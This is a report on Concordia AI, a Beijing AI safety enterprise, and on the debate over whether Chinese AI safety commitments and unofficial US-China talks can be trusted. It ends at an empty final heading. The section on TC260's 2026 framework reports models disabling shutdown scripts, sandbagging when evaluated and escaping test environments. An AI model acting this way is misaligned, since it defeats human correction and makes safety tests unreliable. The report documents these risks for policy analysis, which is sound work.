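# Concordia AI and the debate over engaging China on AI safety

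## What Concordia AI does between China and the West

Concordia AI (安远AI) is a social enterprise in Beijing that works on AI safety and governance. It advises Chinese standards bodies and AI companies, reports in English on how China handles AI risks, and brings Chinese and foreign experts together. It focuses mainly on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Its concerns include AI help with biological or chemical weapons, large cyberattacks, and loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system.

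Concordia AI's work falls within a debate about engagement, meaning working contact with Chinese officials, companies or researchers to reduce shared risks from AI. Supporters think this makes disasters less likely. Sceptics doubt that China's promises are binding, that unofficial talks help, or that a group working inside China's political system can speak freely. Most of this criticism is about the Chinese government or talks in general, and critics seldom name Concordia.

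### Brian Tse and the founding

Brian Tse, the founder and chief executive, was an investment banker at J.P. Morgan before he moved into AI governance, according to the Singapore Conference on AI's *Brian Tse* (2025). He described the rest of his career in an interview on The Cognitive Revolution's podcast episode *Chinese AI*. He started in AI about ten years ago at Tsinghua University and a deep-learning hardware start-up, when AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, was causing excitement in China. He was more interested in the governance questions it raised than in the program itself, and went to Britain to work on them at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group that began at Oxford. There he studied how governments had handled earlier technologies with both civilian and military uses. He then became a senior adviser to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings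 companies and civil society together. Around 2019 he also consulted for OpenAI on the social effects of early language models such as GPT-2 and on how to release them. Back in Beijing, he helped the Beijing Academy of AI, a state-backed laboratory, write one of the first sets of AI ethics principles from a Chinese institution. He founded Concordia around then to connect the Chinese and Western AI worlds he had worked in.

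Brian Tse still holds posts in both China and the West. GovAI's page *Brian Tse* lists him as a policy affiliate there, an adviser to the World AI Conference in Shanghai and a specialist on AI for the China Association for Science and Technology's national think tank. Kwan Yee Ng, a senior programme manager who often speaks for Concordia abroad, has worked at Peking University and at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's page *Kwan Yee Ng*.

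The podcast's host suggested that the nearest Western equivalent to Concordia is FAR.AI, an American safety research group that also runs international meetings. Tse agreed that their missions overlap, but said Concordia's role in Chinese national policy and standards might be a difference.

### Advice on standards and policy

In a May 2024 interview with the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute in New York, Tse explained how voluntary technical standards in China become requirements. Regulators cite a standard in their rules, and over time companies have to treat it as mandatory. Anyone who helps draft a standard can therefore affect what developers later have to test for. Concordia takes part in national standards committees and gives expert advice to government bodies.

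By May 2024, China's AI Industry Alliance, which four central government departments oversee, had chosen Concordia as deputy chief expert of its safety governance committee, according to Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024). The committee turns expert advice into tests and draft standards. Its safety benchmark mostly covered content and data security, but also checked whether a model appealed for rights or showed hostility to humanity.

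It is hard to tell how far Concordia shapes the results. Ng told the Carnegie Council that she believed 17 organisations had been consulted on a benchmark from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government think tank that works closely with the Alliance. An adviser in that system is one of many. Official interest has moved in the direction Concordia favours. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, now has an AI safety working group under Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab. At the group's first meeting, on 31 March 2026, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance", according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. However, many Chinese scientists had been asking for the same thing.

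### Safety work with AI companies

In 2024 Concordia described its second line of work as building up the field of technical safety research in China, through activities such as an AI safety fellowship and a day-long forum at the Beijing Academy's conference in June 2023. By autumn 2025 Tse described it as working directly with leading laboratories and companies to help them write safety frameworks and put safety practices in place. There was a need for this work, because Chinese companies, Ng said in 2024, had been more passive than Western ones in governing their own frontier risks.

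One of Concordia AI's early products was a draft guide in Chinese to best practices for frontier developers, written with two Tsinghua institutes and Shanghai AI Lab. It was released on 9 December 2023 at a forum Concordia chaired in Hong Kong. Concordia hoped other institutions would use the guide as a reference when making their own models safer. Shanghai AI Lab, which is state-backed, went much further in July 2025. According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, the lab published a framework for managing severe risks, written with Concordia, along with results from its own risk evaluations.

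Outsiders can check much more at a laboratory that puts its name to a framework and publishes test results than at a company that only receives advice. Concordia, which has taken consulting fees from firms in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore, called companies' internal ethics and governance "largely a black box" in 2024. It has since built a public platform that tests models from the outside, and launched a second version on 19 July 2026.

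### Reporting, forums and summits

Concordia's third line of work is informing people abroad about AI safety in China. Tse told the Carnegie Council that Chinese specialists follow European AI law and OpenAI's safety research daily, while their foreign counterparts often know very little about comparable work in China. Concordia therefore wrote its first survey of Chinese AI safety, in October 2023, mainly in English. It briefed more than a dozen organisations on the findings, including Google DeepMind, the Brookings Institution and the Tony Blair Institute. A newsletter and yearly editions of the survey followed, the latest on 14 July 2026, according to the archive of Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*.

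Some readers use this material directly in the American debate. The host of The Cognitive Revolution, who said he had never been to China, concluded from Tse's evidence that anyone who cites China to justify recklessness should bear the burden of proof. Readers like him depend heavily on Concordia's selection and framing, which is one reason its independence matters.

Concordia timed its first survey for Britain's decision on whether to invite China to the first global AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park. British officials and experts were debating the question in the summer of 2023. Concordia argued publicly for an invitation and proposed that the summit aim for a shared statement on frontier risks. China's vice-minister of science and technology spoke at the opening session, and China signed the Bletchley Declaration alongside the United States, Britain and the European Union. Tse attended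 the summit in November 2023 and gave the survey to other participants. He has not claimed that Concordia's advocacy secured China's invitation.

At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, Concordia was one of ten academic and civil society organisations with an invitation, and Tse spoke in the ministers' session. Concordia AI published the remarks. He asked governments to agree on international red lines, which he defined as "risks that may be intolerable to the international community", and set out three parts to the scheme:

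- Governments would define the lines. Tse suggested starting from the dangers in the Bletchley Declaration and from five red lines that scientists had agreed on at a recent meeting in Beijing, which covered AI that deceives people or copies itself without human help.
- An international network would keep testing models for early signs of danger. It would have to cover every major centre of frontier development, China included.
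- Results above a set threshold would trigger a response agreed in advance, such as further safety research and human oversight until developers had shown the system to be safe.

The remarks left open who would set the thresholds and what would happen to a country that ignored them.

Concordia also hosts its own meetings. At the Hong Kong forum in December 2023, Anthropic's head of global affairs explained the company's safety levels on the same programme as Zhang Bo, one of the founders of Chinese AI research. Concordia AI held a larger forum at the World AI Conference on 5 July 2024 with the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio and the heads of two Chinese laboratories, and it has returned to the conference in both years since. Its staff work on international projects too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists Ng among its contributors, and *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper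 and Mindermann, 2026) lists Tse on the steering committee of a scientific exchange held in May 2026.

### Tracks of dialogue

Diplomats classify talks by who takes part, and Track 1 means talks between governments. The United States and China held their first Track 1 talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, with little result. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) attributed this to mismatched delegations: the Americans sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. A former Biden official told ChinaTalk, in *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, that Beijing had at first rebuffed the idea of talks, and that the Trump administration later began by dismissing AI safety altogether. Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue* reported that the two governments agreed in May 2026 to try again.

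*Topics for Track IIs*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), defines track 2 dialogue as informal, unofficial contact between private citizens or groups. When some officials join, it becomes track 1.5. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) is the joint text published after a typical track 2 meeting. Former officials and experts from universities, think tanks and industry met off the record in Beijing from 28 to 31 October 2025. Private participants can still have close government ties, as DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) described. Those ties are much of the reason for holding such talks, since they give an idea some chance of reaching a ministry.

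In its 2024 survey, Concordia counted eight track 1.5 or track 2 dialogues between China and Western countries since 2022 that focused on AI. Only two dealt mainly with frontier safety. Most participants were foreign policy and military specialists, and few were scientists or people from industry. Concordia has an interest in this finding, because it contributes technical safety to such talks and Ng manages its part in them, but the finding is consistent with what went wrong at Geneva.

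### The word *anquan*

Much of the exchange between the two sides depends on the word *anquan* (安全), which means both safety and security. English-speaking specialists usually use "AI safety" for protecting people from accidents and misuse, and "AI security" for protecting the systems from attack or theft. Concordia writes "AI safety/security" where it is unclear which one a Chinese document means. Georgetown University's translators had to add a footnote about the word in the title of TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

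In official use, *anquan* can also cover threats to the regime. The later version of that standard names more than 30 risks. Some, such as algorithmic bias and leaks of personal data, are familiar everywhere, but CSET, the Georgetown centre behind the translation, pointed out that others concern how a model answers questions about China's political system and history. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) examined rules from March 2025 that require developers to keep at least 2,000 test questions and refresh them monthly. Violations of "core socialist values" head the list of risks. A set of sample questions linked to the standard places Uyghur cultural preservation under "undermining national unity". The project then asked three Chinese models, in English, to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes. Zhipu's and DeepSeek's models recommended none and praised government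 policy, while Alibaba's named some and gave similar praise, and answers like these count towards safety under the Chinese rules.

*Anquan* means more than censorship. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment argues that the official term has begun to include catastrophic risks, and by September 2026 Concordia's newsletter had reported that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control. It is more useful, though, to check which risks come with a test. TC260's February 2024 standard mentioned deception, self-replication and weapons but set no concrete measures against them. Its content rules required developers to sample at least 4,000 items of training data, 96% of which had to comply.

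### Who holds what

Some Americans reject restraint because they think China would gain from it. The host of The Cognitive Revolution kept hearing this assumption at a conference in Berkeley, including from technical staff at leading AI developers, and Tse attacked it in a *Time* op-ed, *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S*. China hawks regard China as a strategic rival whose assurances should carry little weight in US policy, but not all of them oppose talks. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire expects Beijing to negotiate in bad faith but still wants a narrow dialogue, backed by maximum pressure through export controls. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, would also keep the agenda small, but they base their case more on shared technical dangers than on distrust. Supporters of broader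 engagement include the organisers of a long-running dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua, which Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) credits to mutual interest rather than mutual trust, and Concordia, which proposes common red lines, testing and emergency responses. The Chinese government speaks of keeping AI under human control, as Foreign Minister Wang Yi did in 2024, but does not accept that this means going slower. Its science minister wrote that "development is the greatest security", and in July 2026 President Xi Jinping called at the World AI Conference for wider access to open-source AI, as Sixth Tone's *At World AI Forum, Four Signs China's AI Industry Is Growing Up* reported.

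## Whether China's AI safety commitments can be trusted

Since 2023 the Chinese government and Chinese companies have made many safety commitments, meaning public promises to test for, limit or report dangers from AI. Careful American sceptics acknowledge these promises but doubt they would hold a Chinese developer back if that meant losing ground to an American one. Concordia's Brian Tse has publicly argued the opposite.

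### Control against speed

In September 2026 President Trump called efforts to constrain AI a "sick conspiracy" that would only benefit China (SCSP 2026). McGuire expects Beijing to negotiate in bad faith. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, by Channing Lee of the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, makes a longer argument based on how the Chinese government works.

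Lee thinks Americans mistakenly look for their own debate in China. The American debate is about safety and speed, or how fast models should improve compared with people's ability to test and secure them. In China the main tension is between speed and control, meaning the Communist Party's command over information, data and social order. Speed there covers how fast AI spreads through the economy as well as how fast the models improve. An official could care a great deal about both control and speed and never ask whether to delay a new model until someone has shown it to be safe.

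Lee's main evidence is an essay that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published on 13 September 2026 in a journal affiliated with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. Chen named six kinds of AI risk, beginning with political security. Chen warned that hostile forces could use fake audio, fake video and automated accounts to sharpen social divisions, and that a convincing fabrication about a senior leader could spread quickly and set off unrest. Chen proposed stronger Party leadership, tighter governance of data and online information, better risk monitoring and more home-grown technology, none of which involves slowing AI development. Chen also called AI "the main arena of global technological competition" and wanted the state to treat it as a strategic industry, according to Cowhig's translation in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*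 (2026).

The last part of Lee's argument is about which groups hold power. Lee says Chen's ministry and the CAC prioritise control, while the National Development and Reform Commission and the industry ministry prioritise speed. The latter two carry out "AI Plus", a national plan to spread AI through the economy, which aims for adoption of AI agents and smart devices to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Lee admits that the division is imperfect, since the industry ministry helped write the rules on labelling AI content. A third group, which includes Shanghai AI Lab, some academics and, to a degree, the science ministry, worries about frontier risks, but Lee judges that it has far less authority than the other two.

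Companies respond to the same pressures. According to Lee, Chinese developers worry most immediately about violating regulations on politically sensitive content, which can damage the business now, while a catastrophic risk may be years away. DeepSeek reportedly tests its models for frontier risks but does not publish the results. *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, found no documented safety testing before DeepSeek released the weights of its v3.2 model, and no published safety policy at any leading Chinese company.

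In July 2025, the Carnegie Endowment described a longer pattern in which China's leaders use technology for growth when they feel technologically vulnerable and reassert ideological control when they feel strong. If that is right, China has little reason to accept limits on AI while its leaders believe it is behind, and the limits it adopts later may have little to do with the risks of frontier AI.

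### Beijing's answer to the 2026 slowdown proposals

Sceptics gained another example in September 2026, after Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a "worldwide pacing of the frontier" that he said would need China's cooperation. China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering", and state media called it a "Cold War playbook". Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research group Omdia, said in The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026) that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American firms.

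Part of the reason is that Beijing sees the danger differently. Lily Kuo's report *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (The Straits Times, 2026) suggested that Beijing could respond to a rogue AI simply by cutting the power, blacking out the internet and arresting the people responsible. Catherine Thorbecke, a Bloomberg columnist, argued in *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (The Straits Times, 2026) that Beijing's more immediate fear is people using AI to tear society apart.

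The refusal is weaker evidence about Chinese restraint in general than sceptics suggest. Beijing turned down an American company's plan and backed a UN-led framework instead, according to Free Press Journal's *China Calls For Global AI Governance Framework Amid Rising Concerns Over Technology Risks* (2026). Washington did not offer to slow down either, so there was no American restraint for China to match or exploit. Before meeting Xi Jinping later that month, Trump wrote of AI that "I want to leave it exactly where it is" and added that this was China's position too.

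### Tse's case

Tse set out the opposing view in *Time* in August 2025, and in more detail that autumn to Nathan Labenz, host of The Cognitive Revolution. The op-ed argued that AI safety had become a political priority in Beijing and that Chinese leaders see it as a condition of developing AI quickly. Ding Xuexiang, the vice-premier in charge of science and technology, had said at Davos that nobody can accelerate with confidence without working brakes. Tse was responding to the argument that America need not care about AI safety because China does not.

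Tse relied on five official measures, which differ a good deal in what they demand.

| Measure | What it calls for | Who must act | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third Plenum decision, July 2024 | A system for overseeing AI safety, as part of public safety | Party and government bodies | Depends on later rules; the decision left the system undefined |
| National emergency plan, February 2025 | Preparation for AI risks alongside pandemics and cyberattacks | Officials who handle emergencies | Through the government hierarchy; no test for developers |
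| Politburo study session, April 2025 | Technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response | Officials, who take their priorities from such sessions | Political pressure |
| Rules on generative AI, since 2023 | Safety tests and registration before release | Companies that offer chatbots and similar services to the public | The CAC can withhold approval |
| AI Plus plan, August 2025 | Use of AI across science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and foreign cooperation | Ministries, local governments and industry | Adoption targets |

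The first three are signals from China's top leaders. The Third Plenum was a meeting of the Party's Central Committee, and a specialist interviewed by China Media Project said it was the first time such a senior document had referred to AI safety in the sense of public safety rather than safe content. Tse argues that such signals should be taken seriously because local officials, companies and investors study them to learn the leadership's priorities, and because a direction once set can last for many years. An American executive order, by contrast, may not survive the next president. Tse also said that academics who fear catastrophic risks had briefed the Politburo, which partly answers Lee's point about weak institutions.

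Only the rules on generative AI bind a developer directly. Before releasing a public chatbot, a company must test it for the 31 risks in TC260's standard and give the regulator accounts to try it. There may be several rounds of feedback and retraining before the officials are satisfied. Tse said a model must give acceptable answers to 96% of a set of test questions to pass. By autumn 2025 regulators had registered more than 500 systems and versions, and the op-ed said they had recently removed over 3,500 non-compliant AI products from the market. Labenz considered this stricter than any American requirement at the time.

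China does enforce AI rules, contrary to the claim that its regulators only make speeches. But the rules leave two large gaps in protection against loss of control. Most of the tests they require concern content and everyday harms, as the dispute over *anquan* showed. The rules also exempt models that a company uses only for internal research or sells only to other businesses. A laboratory could therefore train its most capable model and run it internally without filing anything, even though a model can escape its developers' control before the public has used it.

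Tse described another episode that both sides could cite. The first draft of the rules required almost perfectly truthful output. Companies objected during a three-month consultation that no language model could achieve this, and the regulators relaxed the requirement. The change was sensible, but it also showed that industry can get a rule softened. When Labenz asked whether people in China would accept weaker performance for the sake of safety, Tse answered that they do not see safety and capability as zero-sum, but sceptics worry about the cases where the two do conflict.

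Lee and Tse draw different conclusions from the AI Plus plan. Tse stresses that it never mentions artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence, which suggests that China is mainly racing to use AI in its economy. Lee takes the plan as evidence that the state is in a hurry. They can both be right, but a plan about adoption is weak evidence of what laboratories are trying to build. Tse told Labenz that the mainstream of China's AI industry follows the West closely in scaling up large models.

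Concordia's count of research papers is firmer evidence that Chinese interest in AI safety has grown. Its database recorded a couple of Chinese AI safety papers a month in 2023 and 50 to 60 a month by mid-2026, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*. However, the papers reflect what researchers worry about, while companies decide what to release.

### CnAISDA

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is a network of Chinese institutions that represents the country abroad on AI safety. It began in February 2025, alongside the Paris AI summit, as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain and the United States. Its leading figures are Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs; Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner; and Xue Lan, who advises the State Council, China's cabinet. In its founding document, CnAISDA calls for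 early-warning thresholds for AI that could pose catastrophic or existential risks.

CnAISDA has little power. Drawing on dozens of interviews, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) found in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* that its main job was to represent China in international discussions and advise the government. Unlike the British and American institutes, which test frontier models themselves, CnAISDA leaves testing to members such as Shanghai AI Lab, and the quality of those tests is sometimes unclear. The three researchers added in AI Frontiers in October 2025 that it had no dedicated staff, budget of its own or Chinese-language website. An official from the National Development and Reform Commission had confirmed that the government backed it, but its exact relationship with the government was unclear.

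CnAISDA was a platform for foreign engagement, not the institute with domestic testing duties that many observers had expected the Third Plenum's "supervision system" to produce. Singer and colleagues thought the government probably supported it mainly to take part in global discussions. They also saw signs in a speech by Xi that the group might be influencing the leadership, and expected its members to gain more influence than the association itself. This supports Tse's claim that people with access to power take catastrophic risk seriously, but it doesn't give American officials a way to stop a Chinese developer.

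### Company pledges

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, AI companies from several countries promised to publish frameworks defining when a severe risk becomes intolerable and explaining how they would stay below that threshold. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the original signatories. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed a similar domestic pledge through the AI Industry Alliance. Companies renewed the pledge under CnAISDA's name in July 2025, with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks, but DeepSeek was not among them.

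By October 2025, no Chinese signatory of the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, AI Frontiers reported, though compliance was patchy in other countries too. The best sign of progress is the framework that Shanghai AI Lab wrote with Concordia, but the lab is under less commercial pressure than DeepSeek or Alibaba. Companies may well run tests without publishing the results, as DeepSeek reportedly does, but a rival government cannot rely on results it has not seen.

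The record is worst for voluntary commitments, but Beijing could make them mandatory. *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk* argues that published safety policies would be a reasonable way to carry out Xi's call for monitoring and early warning, and that the government already has the means to require them. There may now be more pressure to do so. In *The AI arms race has a new front*, Thorbecke (2026) wrote in December that it was becoming harder for China's AI industry to treat safety as a side issue.

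### The 2026 framework on loss of control

TC260 has published an AI safety framework every September since 2024, under the CAC's guidance. The first edition said a future AI might obtain resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. The second added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and a principle of "preventing loss of control", according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

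Much of this has moved from the future into the present in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), released on 14 September. Its preface warns that AI is beginning to improve itself recursively and asks whether the pace and direction will outrun human prediction and control. The section on model risks cites industry reports of three kinds of behaviour:

- Some models ignored an instruction to shut down and altered or disabled the shutdown script so that they could carry on with a task.
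- Some recognised that they were under evaluation and then performed worse on purpose or hid what they had done.
- Some broke out of a test environment to improve their scores and entered real outside systems.

The framework concludes that such behaviour could defeat human intervention and make safety tests unreliable. Western safety researchers have the same worries, and these passages are hard to explain as censorship under another name. They also give Tse's case evidence that was not available in 2025. The framework's principle on loss of control calls for a system of monitoring, risk warning and emergency response, which Xi had asked for at the Politburo session 17 months earlier. The leadership's signal did reach the technical committee, as Tse would have predicted, but the committee was still describing a system that had yet to be built.

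The framework is also guidance, with no legal force of its own. Wen Yuheng, a law professor at China University of Political Science and Law, said on state television that regulators can use it as a yardstick when dealing with a company, and that following it may win a company customers' trust, as 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) reported. Another specialist described plans to combine company self-assessment, outside verification and official spot checks. But sceptics can point to Wang Zhiwei, a division head at a CAC technical centre, who said that regular professional testing of models' guardrails still urgently needed to be put in place, according to 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026).

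TC260's priorities are also mixed. The same framework calls innovation and development the first priority, and its list of safety risks includes foreign export controls that cut off China's supply of chips and software. In May 2026 the CAC and other departments issued more specific guidelines for AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. The guidelines tell developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and reserve final decisions for users. Anthropic has called for independent monitors inside AI companies, but China has not proposed them.

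### Two disagreements in one

People who argue about China's sincerity are often also arguing about whether the United States should want to race. To separate the two questions, suppose both countries have agreed to slow down, and each must decide whether to keep the agreement without knowing what the other will do. The made-up scores below show how good each outcome is for the United States. One column is for an American who thinks racing is dangerous even for the winner, and the other is for an American who thinks a lead over China is worth the added danger.

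| Outcome | Racing is dangerous for everyone | A lead is worth the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the agreement | 10 | 10 |
| The US keeps it, China breaks it | 0 | 0 |
| The US breaks it, China keeps it | 6 | 12 |
| Both break it | 2 | 2 |

Let *p* be the probability that China keeps the agreement. For the United States, keeping it has an expected payoff of 10*p* in either column. In the first column, breaking it has an expected payoff of 6*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 4*p* + 2, so the United States should keep the agreement if *p* is above one third. In this column, evidence about whether China will keep the agreement can therefore settle the choice. At *p* = 0.2, breaking the agreement is better for the United States, by 2.8 to 2, and at *p* = 0.6, keeping it is better, by 6 to 4.4.

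In the second column, breaking the agreement is worth 12*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 10*p* + 2, which is always 2 more than keeping it. Even if this American were certain that China would keep its word, they would still do better by breaking the agreement, because they would rather be ahead of a restrained China than level with it.

Concordia's evidence is mainly about *p*. Binding tests before release, the spread of Xi's instructions and the new language on loss of control are reasons to raise it, while unfulfilled pledges and a safety association without staff are reasons to keep it low. Brian Hengesbaugh, a technology lawyer, argues in *Why runaway AI development does not serve China's interests* that China has its own reasons to want stronger controls, but Lawfare, an American site on law and national security, points to a fear in both countries that slowing down could mean losing. None of this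 yields a precise figure, but it is enough to reject the assumption Tse set out to attack, that *p* is zero.

Evidence that China takes AI safety seriously does much less to persuade people who want the United States to win the AI race. An American president could think the race worth winning even if the Chinese government took safety entirely seriously. Trump said that China, too, wanted AI left as it was, but he still intended to outpace China. To change that position, an advocate of restraint would need evidence on how often developers lose control of powerful models, how long a lead lasts and whether the winner would escape the damage. The Carnegie Endowment argues that AI catastrophes could spill across borders, which is directly relevant to whether the winner would escape. Tse's reading of AI Plus is also somewhat relevant, since a lead in AGI may be less urgent if China is not pursuing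 AGI.

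## Whether unofficial talks with Chinese experts make AI safer

An American who thinks racing is dangerous still has to judge whether China would keep an agreement to slow down. Track 2 talks, in which private experts meet without officials, are one way to find out, and they may also give the two governments something to agree on. Concordia takes part in some of these talks, but the critics object to track 2 in general.

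### From a private meeting to a government

The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run an unofficial, or track 2, dialogue on AI and national security for seven years. Its members include R. David Edelman, a former American official, and Xiao Qian, the deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy. Experts in such dialogues usually talk off the record, so they can try out a proposal without anyone quoting it as their government's position. They may later publish a text both sides accept, as the digital economy dialogue did in 2025.

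In a July 2026 Brookings podcast, Edelman said that officials have little time for 100-hour dialogues or 50-page studies of every issue. Outside experts can do that work, he said, find places where the two countries' policies might overlap and pass the results to their governments. Each government can then adopt some of the ideas or walk away, and in the meantime it can deny any part in them.

Some topics suit unofficial talks better than others. Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues looked for common ground in more than 40 Chinese and American policy and company documents in *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* (2025). They recommended that governments discuss tests for dangerous capabilities and ways to keep powerful models from non-state groups. They suggested that unofficial, or "track 2", talks cover newer approaches to safety and governance.

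### Experts who cannot commit anyone

A Chinese professor cannot promise what the Chinese government will do. Ryan Hass, another former official in the Brookings dialogue, told Edelman that he had heard scepticism about track 2 both in government and since leaving it. Edelman conceded the point about commitments, accepting that private experts are not the government, and said track 2 could never claim more access than official talks. Both men were defending their own dialogue, but Edelman hoped only that it would supply better ideas than officials would otherwise have.

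Private experts can be more useful as a source of ideas because they lack authority. A scholar can name a condition without starting a negotiation, which an official cannot do. In May 2026 Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wrote that China could exchange incident reports and testing methods with the United States, but would not accept being placed in a risk assessment system that Washington had designed alone. Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue* translated this and similar views for foreign readers, and noted that they helped shape the debate in China but were not official policy. American negotiators could therefore learn of a likely Chinese condition four months before the first round of talks.

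Chinese companies are harder to reach. In July 2026 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, visited Beijing, Hangzhou and Shanghai on its first such trip in seven years. Officials, diplomats, think tank experts and business representatives met the delegation, but leading technology companies did not. *Chinese tech firms' 'snub' to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution* (Razdan, 2026) reports that Mike Kuiken, the commission's vice-chairman, called this "itself a data point". Analysts saw the refusal as a sign that Beijing had become more selective about AI diplomacy.

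The companies may have had their own reasons, since the commission reports to Congress on China's military and technological progress and arrived while Washington was accusing the Chinese developer Moonshot AI of improperly using Anthropic's models. They might still agree to a technical discussion with foreign scientists. But the people who decide when to release a Chinese model are mostly missing from track 2 as well, since Concordia's own 2024 survey found few participants from industry. Concordia works with some of these companies and can give Americans a second-hand account of their thinking.

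### What talks can leak

Talks can also give away too much. The 2024 analysis from IAPS, by Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams, separates two kinds of leak.

They call the first one proliferation, meaning that participants pass on knowledge that helps a rival build AI with offensive uses, or with civilian abilities that also have military value. Even safety research can help a rival in this way. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and developers train the model towards the answers those people prefer. This makes the model easier to steer, and so more useful to an army or an intelligence service. Research into how models work internally also seems to have helped developers build models that can handle longer texts.

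The second kind is unintended capabilities disclosure, in which a rival learns how advanced a country's AI is against that government's wishes. Participants might reveal this on purpose to build trust, or by accident. For instance, if someone mentions that a developer has started testing for a particular danger, listeners could infer that the developer's models are close to posing that danger. A rival could then attack a known weakness, or act more boldly because it is more certain of what it faces.

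It is less clear whether disclosure would also speed up an AI race. Guest and Williams cite two mathematical models. In the earlier one, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, more disclosure makes a race more dangerous. In the later one, by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, this happens only if a small lead in performance makes a developer much more likely to win.

Guest and Williams respond to the leak objection by recommending that topics be chosen carefully. They consider a topic fairly safe if people can discuss it without drawing on unpublished technical details or unpublished information about what either side's AI can do. Red lines, new international institutions, published research on AI dangers and lessons from regulation all meet this standard. So do a few technical subjects, such as how to prevent accidents when many AI systems interact, as simpler trading programs did in the 2010 "flash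 crash". They are more wary of discussing which dangers regulators should tackle first, because experts may draw on tests of unreleased models, and of discussing a government's intentions, because experts may reveal its AI strategy.

Talks with a safe agenda can still pose security risks. The analysis does not cover espionage, including the possibility that attending makes participants easier targets.

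Some former American officials told the South China Morning Post that AI safety talks would also give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). That is a real benefit, but Chinese participants can learn about American weaknesses in the same way, which is what worries American sceptics. Whether the exchange favours the United States depends on which side has more to hide and which is more careful about what it reveals.

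### Concordia's American trip

Concordia's visit to the United States in autumn 2026 is one test of these criteria. In October a delegation briefed technical staff and other employees at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters on China's approach to AI safety. Concordia also met technology companies in New York and Washington, appeared at an invitation-only AI conference in Berkeley and took part in events around the United Nations General Assembly. *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* (Maxwell, 2026) takes these details from a Politico report, which added that Google DeepMind had joined discussions hosted by Concordia. Anthropic did not respond to Politico's questions.

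Brian Tse and Kwan Yee Ng said the conversations were about Chinese AI research, safety concerns and how countries might coordinate to slow the development of more powerful systems. Ng said American researchers particularly wanted to know whether China would consider slowing down if the United States agreed to do the same, and how seriously Chinese companies and researchers took the risks.

The table applies the IAPS criteria to each topic.

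| Topic | Could it help a rival build AI? | Could it reveal capabilities or strategy? | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's approach to AI safety | Unlikely, since the main rules and standards are public | Unlikely | Lower |
| Chinese AI research | Yes, if it includes unpublished methods | Yes, if it includes unreleased models | Depends on the material |
| How seriously Chinese companies and researchers take the risks | Unlikely | Possibly, if a company's sudden alarm reflects its own tests | Lower, if based on public evidence |
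| How countries could coordinate a slowdown | Unlikely | Unlikely, if limited to institutions and rules | Lower |
| Whether China would slow down if the United States did | Unlikely | Yes, because it concerns a government's intentions | Higher |

The riskiest topic is also the one on which an answer would be most useful. Beijing had rejected Anthropic's proposal for a slowdown, but it had never had to respond to an offer from an American government. If Concordia relied only on public statements, it would leak nothing, but its answer would add little to what was already public. An answer based on private conversations with Chinese officials would be more useful but would carry the risk that Guest and Williams describe.

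The IAPS criteria also apply to the hosts. OpenAI's technical staff are more likely than Concordia's to know what an unreleased American model can do, and a very specific question from them about cyberattacks could suggest what they had seen in testing. Maxwell reported no commitment, joint project or leak of confidential information. The trip is evidence that American researchers want to know about Chinese intentions, but it is weaker evidence that the briefings made anyone safer.

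### Talks in place of results

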